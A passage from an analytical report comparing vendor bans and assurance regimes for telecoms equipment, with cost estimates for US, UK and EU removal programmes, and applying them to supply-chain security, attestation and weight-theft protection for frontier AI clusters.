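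The idea that bans make buyers careless is a plausible guess, but no measurements here support it. The Salt Typhoon breaches show that attackers can get in through permitted suppliers' equipment, but not that American operators neglected that equipment because regulators had restricted Chinese companies. Better evidence would come from comparing how quickly operators installed security fixes before and after a ban, and over the same period for similar operators in countries without one.

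A ban could also make buyers more careful. An operator that has to list one supplier's parts, as German operators did in 2023, may find other problems while making the list.

Dependence on the remaining makers is a more predictable problem. Suppose each maker has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that forces customers to shut down its equipment, and that these flaws are independent. A buyer that splits its equipment equally among four makers has about an 8% chance of losing at least a quarter of it in a given year, while a buyer with only one maker has a 2% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but a flaw leaves the second buyer with no working equipment. With two makers, the chance of losing everything in a given year falls to 0.04%.

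Nemec and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for keys, which is to have two or more independent programs help generate each one, so that a mistake in one program would not ruin the key. This would also protect against a maker that deliberately weakened its part. But it would require changes to existing systems, and some of the methods are too slow for small chips.

Buyers also have to check that their suppliers are really independent. Before ROCA became public, a cautious company might have bought laptops from one brand and login tokens from another and still had Infineon's faulty library in both.

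## What does each approach cost, and who pays?

A ban can force operators to replace working equipment early, which may delay their other projects. The remaining suppliers face less competition, so they can raise their prices. The banned suppliers' home country may also retaliate against companies outside telecoms. Compensation moves some of these costs from operators to taxpayers but doesn't reduce any of them.

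An assurance regime rarely forces anyone to discard working equipment. Its costs are spread over many tests and reviews and recur with every new product and version.

### The American removal programme

The best record of actual spending comes from the United States. In December 2020 Congress appropriated $1.9 billion, mostly to reimburse small telecoms companies for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment. The companies' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), so in 2022 the FCC could promise them only 39.5% of their approved costs. In 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the money arrived in spring 2025.

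The $4.98 billion is a budget, and by 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims for work and equipment. By mid-June companies had certified that 53 of the 126 projects run by smaller carriers were complete, up from 13 in the December report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the projects had a deadline of 8 May, and the FCC gave extensions to most of the companies that missed it.

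A lack of money probably explains much of the early delay, but full funding didn't remove every obstacle. In the latest progress reports, about 35% of companies reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% reported a worker shortage, 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or site access.

The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, partly with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction (FCC, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports that the auction drew $3.572 billion in winning bids. Mobile companies supplied that money, but the public still paid for the programme, since the government could have spent the proceeds on something else. One larger company, Level 3, was promised only 29.79% of its approved costs and will presumably have to cover the rest itself.

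The telecoms consultancy Strand Consult calls comparisons with Europe misleading because the American programme served small rural carriers rather than nationwide networks. That is a good reason not to multiply the American cost per customer by Europe's population. The programme's delays are more relevant to Europe, because operators there would also compete for equipment and workers.

### Britain's estimate of £2 billion

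In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the core of mobile networks and capped its share of the rest. In July it banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and required them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the two decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, which the government left operators to pay.

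Strand Consult thinks the real burden was much lighter. It cites the operator BT, which told investors that the restrictions would cost about £100 million a year for five years, around 2.4% of its annual investment, and that much of this was planned spending brought forward. BT gave that figure on 30 January 2020, when it faced only a cap, but Strand Consult's argument still holds because BT said in July that it could absorb the full removal within the same £500 million.

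The government later moved the deadline for clearing the core from January to December 2023. There seems to be no official total of what operators have spent, and the 2027 deadline is still a year away. Britain's 5G is not among Europe's best, which Strand Consult attributes to slow merger reviews. The ban may also have contributed, but the two effects are hard to separate.

### Four forecasts for Europe

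Forecasts of the cost of the EU's proposed ban range from about €10 billion to €370 billion, mostly because they cover different things. All four forecasts below are for the January 2026 text, written before member states abandoned the country list, so the final law could cost a different amount.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost of a vendor ban at €3.4 to 4.3 billion a year for three years. In July, GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, put it at €30 to 40 billion in *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026). Strand Consult responded with its own calculation for Germany. The largest estimate, reported by the South China Morning Post, comes from the accounting firm KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU (CCCEU), which represents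 Chinese companies.

| | European Commission | GSMA Intelligence | Strand Consult | CCCEU and KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | €10.2–12.9 billion over three years | €30–40 billion | €2.5 billion, Germany only | €367–370 billion over five years |
| Funder | The EU | Seven operator groups | None named | Not clear |
| What it counts | Mobile operators' costs | Equipment and installation in mobile, fixed and transport networks | 5G radio equipment | Direct and wider losses in 18 sectors |
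| Deducts normal replacement? | Not clear | No deduction mentioned | No | Not clear |

The Commission and the mobile industry disagree less than their totals suggest. GSMA Intelligence's figure for mobile networks alone is €16 to 22 billion. At the midpoints of the estimates, fixed and transport networks, which the Commission didn't count, account for about two-thirds of the gap. GSMA Intelligence complains that the Commission did not use operators' data, and the European Parliament's research service also found analytical gaps in the impact assessment, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

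GSMA Intelligence used data from operators that had an interest in the result. The seven sponsors, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone, estimated their own replacement costs, and Paperjam points out that they would have to bear part of those costs. The sponsors have about 44% of the EU's mobile connections, so the analysts calculated an average cost per connection and extended it to the rest of the market. They assumed that every other operator would face the same average for the upper figure, and that operators whose recorded suppliers over the past ten years included no high-risk company would face no cost for the lower one.

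The upper cost estimate is probably too high, because 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with high-risk suppliers' equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the other operators in GSMA Intelligence's database. But neither cost estimate includes disruption to service or the remaining book value of discarded equipment.

### How much replacement would have happened anyway?

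Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* disputes the industry's estimate mainly because operators regularly replace equipment anyway. Two of Denmark's three networks used only high-risk suppliers, and their owners switched while upgrading from 4G to 5G. Strand Consult says this did not delay Danish 5G, which the measurement company OpenSignal ranked first in Europe in June 2026.

This is good evidence that switching vendors can be cheap when it is well timed, but some operators, including Germany's, have already missed that chance. Strand Consult expects the EU law to take effect in 2028 and the removals to finish around 2031, so some of the work might coincide with the upgrade to 6G.

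The burden would also be very uneven. Strand Consult estimates that at the start of 2026 high-risk suppliers accounted for 70% of the equipment in Austria, 67% in Bulgaria, 65% in Hungary, 58% in Germany, 49% in Greece, 43% in Italy and 24% in Spain. The EU-wide share was about 30%, and the consultancy expects it to fall to 20–25% before the law applies. About 60 of the EU's roughly 100 5G networks already had no equipment from these suppliers.

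Strand Consult estimates the cost for Germany by multiplying 46,000 sites by about €50,000 each, which comes to €2.3 billion, though it reports €2.5 billion. Deutsche Telekom's share would be €1.1 billion, nearly four times the €300 million that Strand Consult thinks the company spends on German radio equipment each year. Strand Consult stresses that this is a one-time investment, but fitting almost four years of spending into three would still leave less money for other projects.

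### Where the figures in Chinese state media come from

In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said earlier assessments had found the law could cost the EU more than €360 billion over five years, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). This matches the estimate by CCCEU and KPMG, in which direct losses such as replacing hardware make up only €146.2 billion. Social losses, including lower efficiency and delayed digitalisation, make up at least €103 billion, according to Yicai's *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*. Telecoms accounts for about €57 billion of the total. Strand Consult says KPMG's Chinese firm prepared the study and that Strand's 13 questions about the method went unanswered.

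Global Times also reported a warning from 17 European telecoms chief executives that replacement could cost up to €40 billion. They gave the warning in an open letter, Connect Europe's *Correcting the course to support European Tech Leadership*, on 15 September. The figure matches the top of GSMA Intelligence's range, and the heads of three of that study's sponsors signed the letter. 唐 (2026), in *欧洲电信巨头高管反对禁用中国设备，中方回应*, relaying a Euronews report, describes the figure as the cost of banning all suppliers from outside the EU, but GSMA Intelligence had counted only three Chinese suppliers, Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome.

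On 13 October, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily repeated the chief executives' warning in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*. It also cited a figure of €141 billion from a study that Connect Europe commissioned from Assembly Research. That is what operators have spent since 2021, so it doesn't measure the cost of a ban.

In November the Austrian operator Magenta also cited the €40 billion estimate, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). Magenta's owner, Deutsche Telekom, helped pay for that estimate. Its competitor Drei gave its own figure of several hundred million euros for several thousand sites. Drei's figure is broadly compatible with Strand Consult's method, since 5,000 sites at €50,000 each would cost €250 million.

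### Higher prices and retaliation

A ban can raise costs even for operators that never bought from the banned company. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. GSMA Intelligence assumes that Ericsson has 40% of the EU market for mobile network equipment, Huawei and Nokia 25% each, ZTE 7%, and Samsung and all others 1% each:

40² + 25² + 25² + 7² + 1² + 1² = 2,901

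If Huawei and ZTE left and the other vendors took over their sales in proportion to their own market shares, Ericsson would have 58.8% of the market and Nokia 36.8%, and the index would rise to 4,816. From the market shares and typical profit margins, GSMA Intelligence calculates that prices could rise by 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport. That would add about €8.5 billion to purchases planned for 2027 to 2030. This figure can't simply be added to the €30 to 40 billion, because the two calculations overlap.

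GSMA Intelligence calls this method a screening tool and says it does not predict actual prices. The method leaves out new competitors, for example. Strand Consult replies that Europe makes up only about 12% of world demand for radio equipment, and that prices generally fell over two decades while the number of major suppliers dropped from more than 20 to a handful. Europe's small share of demand is a reason to expect a smaller price rise. The past fall in prices is a weaker argument, because better technology might have lowered prices even further if more suppliers had been competing.

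The cost of retaliation is harder to estimate, and there seems to be no public figure for the EU. Sweden is a small example. Its regulator excluded Huawei and ZTE from 5G in October 2020, and Ericsson later reported that its sales in mainland China in the second quarter of 2021 were 2.5 billion kronor lower than a year earlier. Ericsson might have expected to gain from its rivals' exclusion. In a wider dispute, carmakers or farmers could lose money even though they have no say over network equipment.

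### What assurance costs

There is no official price list for a Common Criteria or NESAS evaluation, and laboratories generally negotiate their fees in private. A 2006 survey by the US Government Accountability Office found that Common Criteria evaluations at levels 2 to 4 cost from roughly $100,000 to several hundred thousand dollars and took from a few months to about two years. Those figures are too old to use in a budget, but they suggest that one evaluation costs far less than replacing a network.

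Makers also have to pay their own engineers to prepare documents and answer evaluators' questions, and different countries may ask for separate certificates. In *Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act*, the German industry association Bitkom asks member states to recognise one another's certificates to avoid this duplication. Bitkom also objects to a plan to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, charge makers fees, and wants public money to cover part of the cost. It thinks ENISA would need 18 to 24 months to draft a good certification scheme, not the proposed 12. No laboratory could issue a certificate under the scheme until it was finished.

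Firmware updates multiply the work of evaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five suppliers each sell ten products and release four firmware versions of each product a year. Evaluators would then have 200 releases a year to check. This would take nine full-time experts if each release needed two weeks of an expert's time, and nearly 60 if each needed three months. There seems to be no public count of how many people in Europe could do this work well. AI-written proofs could cut the labour sharply, but people would still have to choose what to prove.

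With physical inspection, the buyer also pays for the hardware it destroys. Opening 1,000 accelerators, at an assumed $40,000 each, would destroy $40 million in hardware. Opening ten would destroy $400,000, and the laboratory's time might well cost more than the hardware.

Governments need staff for both approaches. The European Commission expects its whole cybersecurity package to cost ENISA up to €161.3 million and national authorities up to €80 million over five years. Those sums also pay for work unrelated to certification, so they don't show what assurance alone would cost the state.

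The costs grow in different ways and fall on different people:

| Cost | Who pays first | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Early replacement | Operators, or taxpayers if there is compensation | Installed units and their remaining life |
| Higher prices | All buyers of that equipment | Future purchases and the loss of competitors |
| Retaliation | Exporters, often in other industries | Trade with the banned supplier's country |
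| Certification and code review | Makers, who may raise prices | Suppliers, products and versions |
| Physical sampling | Buyers | Production runs and units opened |
| Checks on every unit | Buyers | Units delivered |

Customers may eventually face higher bills or slower improvements. GSMA Intelligence expects mostly slower improvements, because competition makes it hard for mobile operators to raise prices.

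### When is a ban worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how large a benefit a ban needs. The numbers here are illustrative. If a ban costs C and a successful attack would cost L, the ban breaks even when it reduces the chance of that attack by C/L. With a ban costing €500 million and an attack costing €20 billion:

500 million / 20 billion = 0.025

The ban must therefore cut the chance of the attack by 2.5 percentage points, for instance from 6% to 3.5%, over the years the banned equipment would have been in use.

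The €500 million figure assumes that an operator replaces everything and that none of the equipment was due for replacement. If the equipment lasts ten years and has four left, the operator loses four-tenths of its useful life, worth about €200 million. If the operator hasn't bought anything yet, excluding the supplier costs only the difference in price. On a €500 million order, that is €120 million if permitted suppliers charge 24% more, or €50 million if they charge 10% more.

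| Situation | Extra cost | Required cut in the chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Replace new equipment | €500 million | 2.5 points |
| Replace equipment with four of ten years left | €200 million | 1 point |
| Exclude before purchase, prices 24% higher | €120 million | 0.6 points |
| Exclude before purchase, prices 10% higher | €50 million | 0.25 points |

In this example, excluding the supplier before purchase raises the equipment price by 10%. Replacing new equipment after purchase would need ten times the benefit to justify its cost, which is a strong financial argument for deciding on a ban before operators buy.

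A ban removes only part of the risk. If it removes a fifth, the total chance of attack has to be at least 12.5% to justify replacing new equipment, but only 1.25% to justify paying 10% more at purchase. Nobody knows the real chance, so this calculation can't establish whether a particular ban is worthwhile, only how likely its supporters must believe an attack to be. The same test applies to assurance. A €20 million inspection programme would have to cut the chance of attack by at least 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost.

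Whether a ban is worth its cost also depends on whose losses count. An attack that shut down a national network might cost the country €20 billion but the operator only €1 billion. For the operator, spending €500 million on replacement would break even only if it cut the chance of attack by at least 50 percentage points. A ban can therefore be a bad investment for the operator's shareholders but a good one for the country. Compensating operators is one way to close that gap, though it also rewards those that kept buying from a supplier after governments had warned them.

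## Which approach suits the hardware of a frontier AI cluster?

An AI developer planning a new cluster has an advantage over Germany's mobile operators because it hasn't bought the equipment yet, so excluding a supplier costs only the difference in price. It will also face the choice again within a few years, because accelerators go out of date much faster than base stations. Wistron, one of Nvidia's contract manufacturers, was already making boards for Nvidia's GB300 systems in volume when it opened a plant in Dallas in July 2026, and it planned to move on to the next generation (Lee, *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*, 2026).

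### How a cluster differs from a phone network

A cluster's owner has very few suppliers to choose from at some stages of production. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the accelerators that American labs use, and TSMC makes the main chips for all four. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory. A lab that distrusted TSMC would have to wait years for someone to redesign the chips for another fab.

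Assembly is also concentrated, mainly in Taiwanese firms. Foxconn aims to build half of the world's AI servers, and its production is fully booked through 2028 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*). These firms increasingly build close to their American customers. Foxconn is expanding production in the United States and Mexico (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*), and Wiwynn has opened a factory in Socorro, Texas (Yu, 2026, *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub*). Server makers are also expanding in California, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Taiwan (Lee, 2026, *Server ODMs race to expand globally as parts shortages bite*). Two identical servers from one company may therefore come from different continents, and a rule based on place of production could treat them differently.

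The largest buyers have more power over their suppliers than a mobile operator has over Ericsson. They write the specifications for their servers and can ask chip designers for security features. But because factories are booked for two years, a smaller buyer that makes difficult demands may lose its place in the queue.

AI clusters also differ from phone networks in what an attacker can steal. A phone network must constantly send its customers' data off-site, whereas a developer has no reason to send its model weights to a stranger. IAPS points out that weights are unusually defensible because they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and they are hard to smuggle out over a network unnoticed. Traffic inside the cluster is hard to inspect, however, because so much data moves between machines. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by an American think tank, warns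 that an attacker who compromises the management controllers could spread from one machine across the whole cluster.

### What would a ban on Chinese brands cost an American lab?

Excluding Chinese brands of complete servers would be very little burden for an American lab, which probably would not have chosen them anyway. The lab can buy from Dell, HPE or Supermicro, or have a Taiwanese manufacturer build to its own design, and these suppliers already get the newest accelerators.

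Optical transceivers are a much harder case. These plug-in parts turn electrical signals into light and back, so data can travel between racks through glass fibre. A cluster with 100,000 accelerators may need several hundred thousand of them. Chinese companies, led by Innolight and Eoptolink, supply about two-thirds of the world's units, according to Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026). *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's market share at 56%.

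In August 2026 the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers, and American cloud companies stood to pay for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Microsoft lobbied against the ban, and an industry group warned that it could halt data-centre construction (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*). In September the FCC left transceivers out of its final equipment rules (Kwon, 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*).

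The shortage is real, although the industry had an interest in making the ban sound disastrous. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of one fast type, the 800-gigabit transceiver, will fall 40 to 60% short of demand through 2027. If production meets half of demand and Chinese companies make two-thirds of those transceivers, the remaining makers could meet only a sixth of world demand. American buyers might outbid everyone else for those units, but they would pay a lot more. An analyst at Counterpoint Research says Western makers couldn't replace the Chinese companies' volume within one to two years.

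A transceiver also poses a different danger from a server. It has a small controller with its own firmware, so a hostile maker could design it to fail on command. The maker could also design it to copy the data passing through it, but the copy would reveal little if the accelerators encrypted their traffic, and the transceiver would have no way to send it out of an isolated network. The bigger worry is that China might stop exporting transceivers. A sudden American ban would cause the same shortage immediately. Building up a large stock and gradually shifting orders to other makers would address the problem more cheaply. China also has a reason to keep exporting, since according to Kwon its transceiver makers depend on foreign companies for some advanced parts.

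### What a ban on brands leaves uncovered

A server with an American brand name can contain parts from dozens of companies, and the part with the most power over it may be a management controller the buyer has never thought about. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that this controller works independently of the server's operating system and can change start-up settings and install firmware. The draft calls the AI hardware supply chain "concentrated, and poorly secured".

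In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's management-controller firmware that let attackers bypass the login and take over a server. By June the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. A ban on Chinese brands would have made no difference, because AMI is an American company and many server brands use its firmware.

Governments can try to cover these parts by regulating where hardware is made as well as which brand sells it. Lee (2026), in *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus*, reports that the United States has pressed Mexico to limit the use of components made outside North America, particularly in China, in AI hardware. The FCC has also extended its Covered List from named companies to classes of foreign-made products. According to a commentary from the Chinese news site Guancha, these now include routers and power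 inverters, and a product made outside the United States needs conditional approval from the defence or homeland security department to be exempt. This rule also covers a router made in Germany, so it is much broader than a ban on suppliers from hostile states.

Moving assembly to Texas helps security because the finished rack makes a shorter journey and the buyer's staff can visit the factory at short notice. But the factory still installs chips and power supplies from Asia, and a foreign intelligence service can still recruit someone who works there.

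Attackers can also tamper with hardware after delivery. Many developers rent space in buildings they share with other companies. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe American and Chinese companies leasing space in the same data centres, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device or alter hardware. Even a developer that has vetted every supplier still needs locked cages, guards and a record of everyone who touches its machines.

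### How to check every server

If somebody has altered one server out of 12,500, a random sample of 125 has only a 1% chance of including it, so the buyer needs to check every server, which attestation makes possible.

The check begins with the root of trust, the small part of a chip that all its later security checks depend on. During manufacturing, the maker gives each chip a random secret, which the chip uses to create a private key. The maker then signs a certificate for the matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip, so a counterfeit chip can't pass the check by copying a label or serial number.

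When a technician switches on the server, the root of trust starts first, using code that nobody can change after manufacturing. Before handing control to the next program, it calculates that program's hash, a short digest that changes completely if a single bit of the program changes. That program then does the same for the one after it. Engineers call this a measured start-up. The chip combines the hashes in a protected register R:

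R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ m)

Here m is the hash of the next program, ‖ joins two values, and H is the hash function. If the third program in the sequence is malicious, the second has already recorded its hash. The malicious program can add more entries but can't remove that one. To make the register look right again, an attacker would have to find different data that produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function.

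Many devices also refuse to run firmware that the maker hasn't signed. Measurement is still useful because an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, and only the measurement shows that the device is running it.

The buyer's verification computer now sends the server a random number. The root of trust signs this number together with the register's value, and the verification computer checks the signature against the maker's certificate. Because the number is different each time, malware can't replay a report the server produced before it was infected.

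The buyer also wants to know whether all the parts are original. NIST's guide describes a method in which the maker stores information about the components inside each device, and the buyer's staff check it on delivery. The maker can use a signed parts list, called a platform certificate, which the NSA's free tool HIRS can validate. Reading serial numbers from memory is less reliable. SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, warns in a conference presentation that hardware identifiers a server reads this way "may be spoofed". A part with its own root of trust can sign its response, which is much harder to fake.

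Finally, the verifier compares everything with a list of expected values and keeps mismatched servers off the network. If those values come from firmware that an independent reviewer compiled or that AI-assisted proofs cover, rather than from the maker alone, the buyer also learns something about whether the firmware is safe.

The list of expected values takes work to maintain. Suppose each of the 12,500 servers contains 30 devices that can report measurements. That makes 375,000 reports. If 0.1% fail to match because of a late firmware update, staff have 375 alarms to investigate. If nearly all alarms turn out to be harmless, staff may start approving them without looking.

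### Caliptra, SPDM and S.A.F.E.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, gives devices from different companies a common way to exchange these reports. One device fetches another's certificate, sends it a random challenge and requests its measurements. The two can then set up an encrypted connection. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators have supported attestation since the H100 generation. Nvidia's software uses SPDM to open an encrypted session with the accelerator, and customers can compare the accelerator's signed measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

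SPDM carries the report, but the buyer still has to trust the part of the chip that produces it. Caliptra is an open design for that part. Microsoft established it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, says in its presentation *Caliptra* (2025) that anyone can read the specification, circuit description and firmware or build the design into a chip. The group says it is meant for processors, accelerators and drives in data centres. The designers kept its scope small, which leaves reviewers less to read.

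Caliptra derives its signing keys partly from the hash of the firmware it loads. If an attacker replaces the firmware, the chip produces different keys, so the altered firmware can't sign with the original ones.

Large buyers have helped to spread the design. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written after conversations with engineers at the launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the design in every processor, network and storage chip for their data centres. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers are increasingly adopting it. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025. For an October 2026 summit, it listed sessions on Caliptra and related projects with speakers including engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft describes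 the adoption as broad, but it is one of the project's founders. There seems to be no public figure for how many chips in a current AI cluster contain Caliptra.

The Open Compute Project, through which cloud companies and manufacturers share hardware designs, has run a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. since 2023. A device maker hires a security company from an approved list to examine its firmware and source code, and the reviewer publishes a short signed report with the firmware's hash and any unresolved flaws. The same hash can appear in the device's attestation, so a buyer can check whether the device is running the firmware that the reviewer examined. Buyers can rarely check this so directly for products certified under Common Criteria.

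S.A.F.E. shares some weaknesses with other certification schemes. The maker pays the reviewer, and each new firmware version needs a new review. Makers have published reports on individual devices, but nobody seems to have counted how many devices in a typical AI server have a report for their current firmware.

### How a compromised server can still pass

All of this depends on the root of trust not being compromised. Someone who alters it in the factory or steals its key can produce a false report with a valid signature. A buyer can read Caliptra's circuit description but can't easily confirm that the fab made exactly that circuit.

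An attacker can sometimes steal a key without an expensive laboratory. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then produce convincing reports that a machine had protection it lacked. The attack requires physical access, which a technician or a thief in a warehouse would have.

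Accelerators have a related weakness. Thiergart and colleagues note that in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks depend on a secure area of the server's main processor. An attacker who breaks into that area may therefore get past the accelerator's protections. They add that makers of current commercial accelerators don't try to defend against physical attacks.

An attestation report may miss an added component, because attestation covers only programs that have been hashed and devices that have been asked to identify themselves. A tiny chip soldered onto the wires between two genuine chips takes no part in the start-up sequence, so both genuine chips start normally and sign accurate reports while the extra chip intercepts their traffic. The buyer has to look for it by other means, such as photographs and X-rays of sample boards, or encrypt the connection so that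 the chip intercepts nothing useful.

A measurement taken at start-up also cannot detect an intruder who breaks in later through an ordinary flaw. And genuine firmware can be dangerous, as it was in Infineon's certified chips. So a passing report is good evidence against replaced firmware and swapped devices, but weak evidence against a hostile maker or a hardware implant.

### What do security plans for AI labs require?

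*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defined five security levels for AI developers. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, and identified 44 ways to attack them. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among people and documents.

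Several groups have since tried to turn the levels into requirements. At a NIST (2026) workshop in July, speakers presented a RAND standard for level 3, the level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and a framework from CAISI. None is an established standard yet. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack such standards of their own, and leave supply chains and personnel to a separate project. Lawyers who reviewed their draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* think its recommendations could end up in federal purchasing rules.

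The plans all recommend several layers of defence for a lab but differ on how to handle suppliers. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, wants governments to identify key components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places. It also acknowledges that attackers could tamper with products made elsewhere.

Thiergart and colleagues put more weight on assessing each supplier than on which country it comes from. They want labs to keep an inventory of suppliers, buy from approved manufacturers and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. They also want several sources for critical parts where the market allows it, and other safeguards where it doesn't, as is often the case for the most advanced chips. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip factories, could help with some parts, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

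They also disagree about how soon a lab could have this protection. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that isolate their own memory, resist physical tampering and encrypt traffic between chips. Designers have to add these features before a chip is manufactured, so labs must request them years ahead. The draft's target is 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build level 5 facilities today with proven technology.

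The two disagree in large part because they are planning for different uses. RAND's facilities only run finished models, on fixed software and with very limited connections. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, and accepts that these restrictions rule out many other uses. Thiergart and colleagues are planning for a lab where researchers, human or AI, train new models and change their code every day.

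Labs may also be unwilling to pay for any of this. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces won't be enough to get them to that level. A developer, like a mobile operator, bears only part of the loss from an attack.

### Three rules for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose an American lab is buying 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. It could choose one of three rules:

- Exclude every supplier that a hostile state owns or controls, and do no special checks on the rest.
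- Accept any supplier whose products have a certificate.
- Exclude suppliers from hostile states where alternatives exist, check every unit, use tamper-evident shipping and isolate the network.

| | Weight theft | Sabotage | Loss of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by country | Stops excluded makers only | Stops excluded makers only | Avoids dependence on excluded makers, but may worsen shortages |
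| Certification open to all | Finds some flaws and crude backdoors | Finds some flaws and crude backdoors | Keeps more suppliers available, but can't make them deliver |
| Exclusion, unit checks, secure shipping and isolation | Strongest protection | Better, but subtle errors may go unnoticed | Needs spare parts and second suppliers as well |

Excluding vendors by country is cheap for servers, and it removes makers that could send hostile updates for years. But the lab's servers would still be exposed to insiders, tampering in transit and ordinary security flaws, and a spy agency that wants frontier weights badly enough can exploit all three.

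Certification open to all vendors suits this market poorly. An evaluation can take a year or more, and the next generation of accelerators may be on sale by then. The lab also could not tell from a certificate whether someone had opened a crate in transit. Certification would let the lab buy Chinese servers, but it has little need for them. Certification would be more useful for parts that change slowly and appear in many machines, such as roots of trust and network encryptors.

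#### Weight theft

The combined rule protects against theft much better because isolation still works when the other checks fail. Thiergart and colleagues propose a training network with no outside connections. The machines that hold the weights would sit in a separate part of it, behind hardware that caps how much data can leave.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabit per second:

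(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds

An implant that used all of the capped connection would need about 185 days to send the weights, compared with less than three minutes over an ordinary 100-gigabit connection. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would reduce the 185 days to about 46, so the lab should set the cap low enough to leave some margin.

A cap of one megabit per second allows roughly 20,000 words of text per second, which is enough for a research team but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A lab that sells access to its best model therefore can't protect every copy this way. It could keep unreleased models in the isolated cluster and accept more risk for the ones it sells access to. The cap also does little to protect algorithmic insights, since a valuable idea may fit on one page.

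An implant might bypass the network by sending data over radio. Thiergart and colleagues want the machines that hold the weights kept in shielded racks, which would weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A person could still carry a storage drive out, so the lab also needs searches and a rule that nobody enters alone.

#### Sabotage

Isolation offers less protection against sabotage. It blocks commands from outside, but an implant can carry its own trigger, such as a date. If the sabotage causes subtle errors, they are hard to recognise because they could pass for ordinary defects. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips get past today's manufacturing tests and occasionally produce wrong results without any warning.

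The lab can repeat some of its calculations on other machines and compare the results. If an implant corrupts a share f of the steps in a training run and the lab repeats r randomly chosen steps, the chance of repeating at least one corrupted step is:

1 − (1 − f)ʳ

If one step in 10,000 is corrupt, repeating 30,000 steps on other machines gives a 95% chance of including at least one corrupt step. Choosing those machines is difficult. Chips of the same design can produce identical results, which makes comparison easy, but if the designer or the fab added the implant, every chip may make the same error. Chips from another designer probably lack the implant, but they round numbers slightly differently, so a small deliberate error could be mistaken for a rounding difference.

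#### Loss of supply

None of the checks can make a supplier deliver. If 5% of the accelerators fail each year, the lab would need about 10,000 spares to keep the cluster at full strength for two years without deliveries. At $40,000 each, they would cost $400 million. Splitting the order between Nvidia and another designer would help if one of them had problems, but not if TSMC stopped production, since it makes chips for both.

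#### The cost of checking

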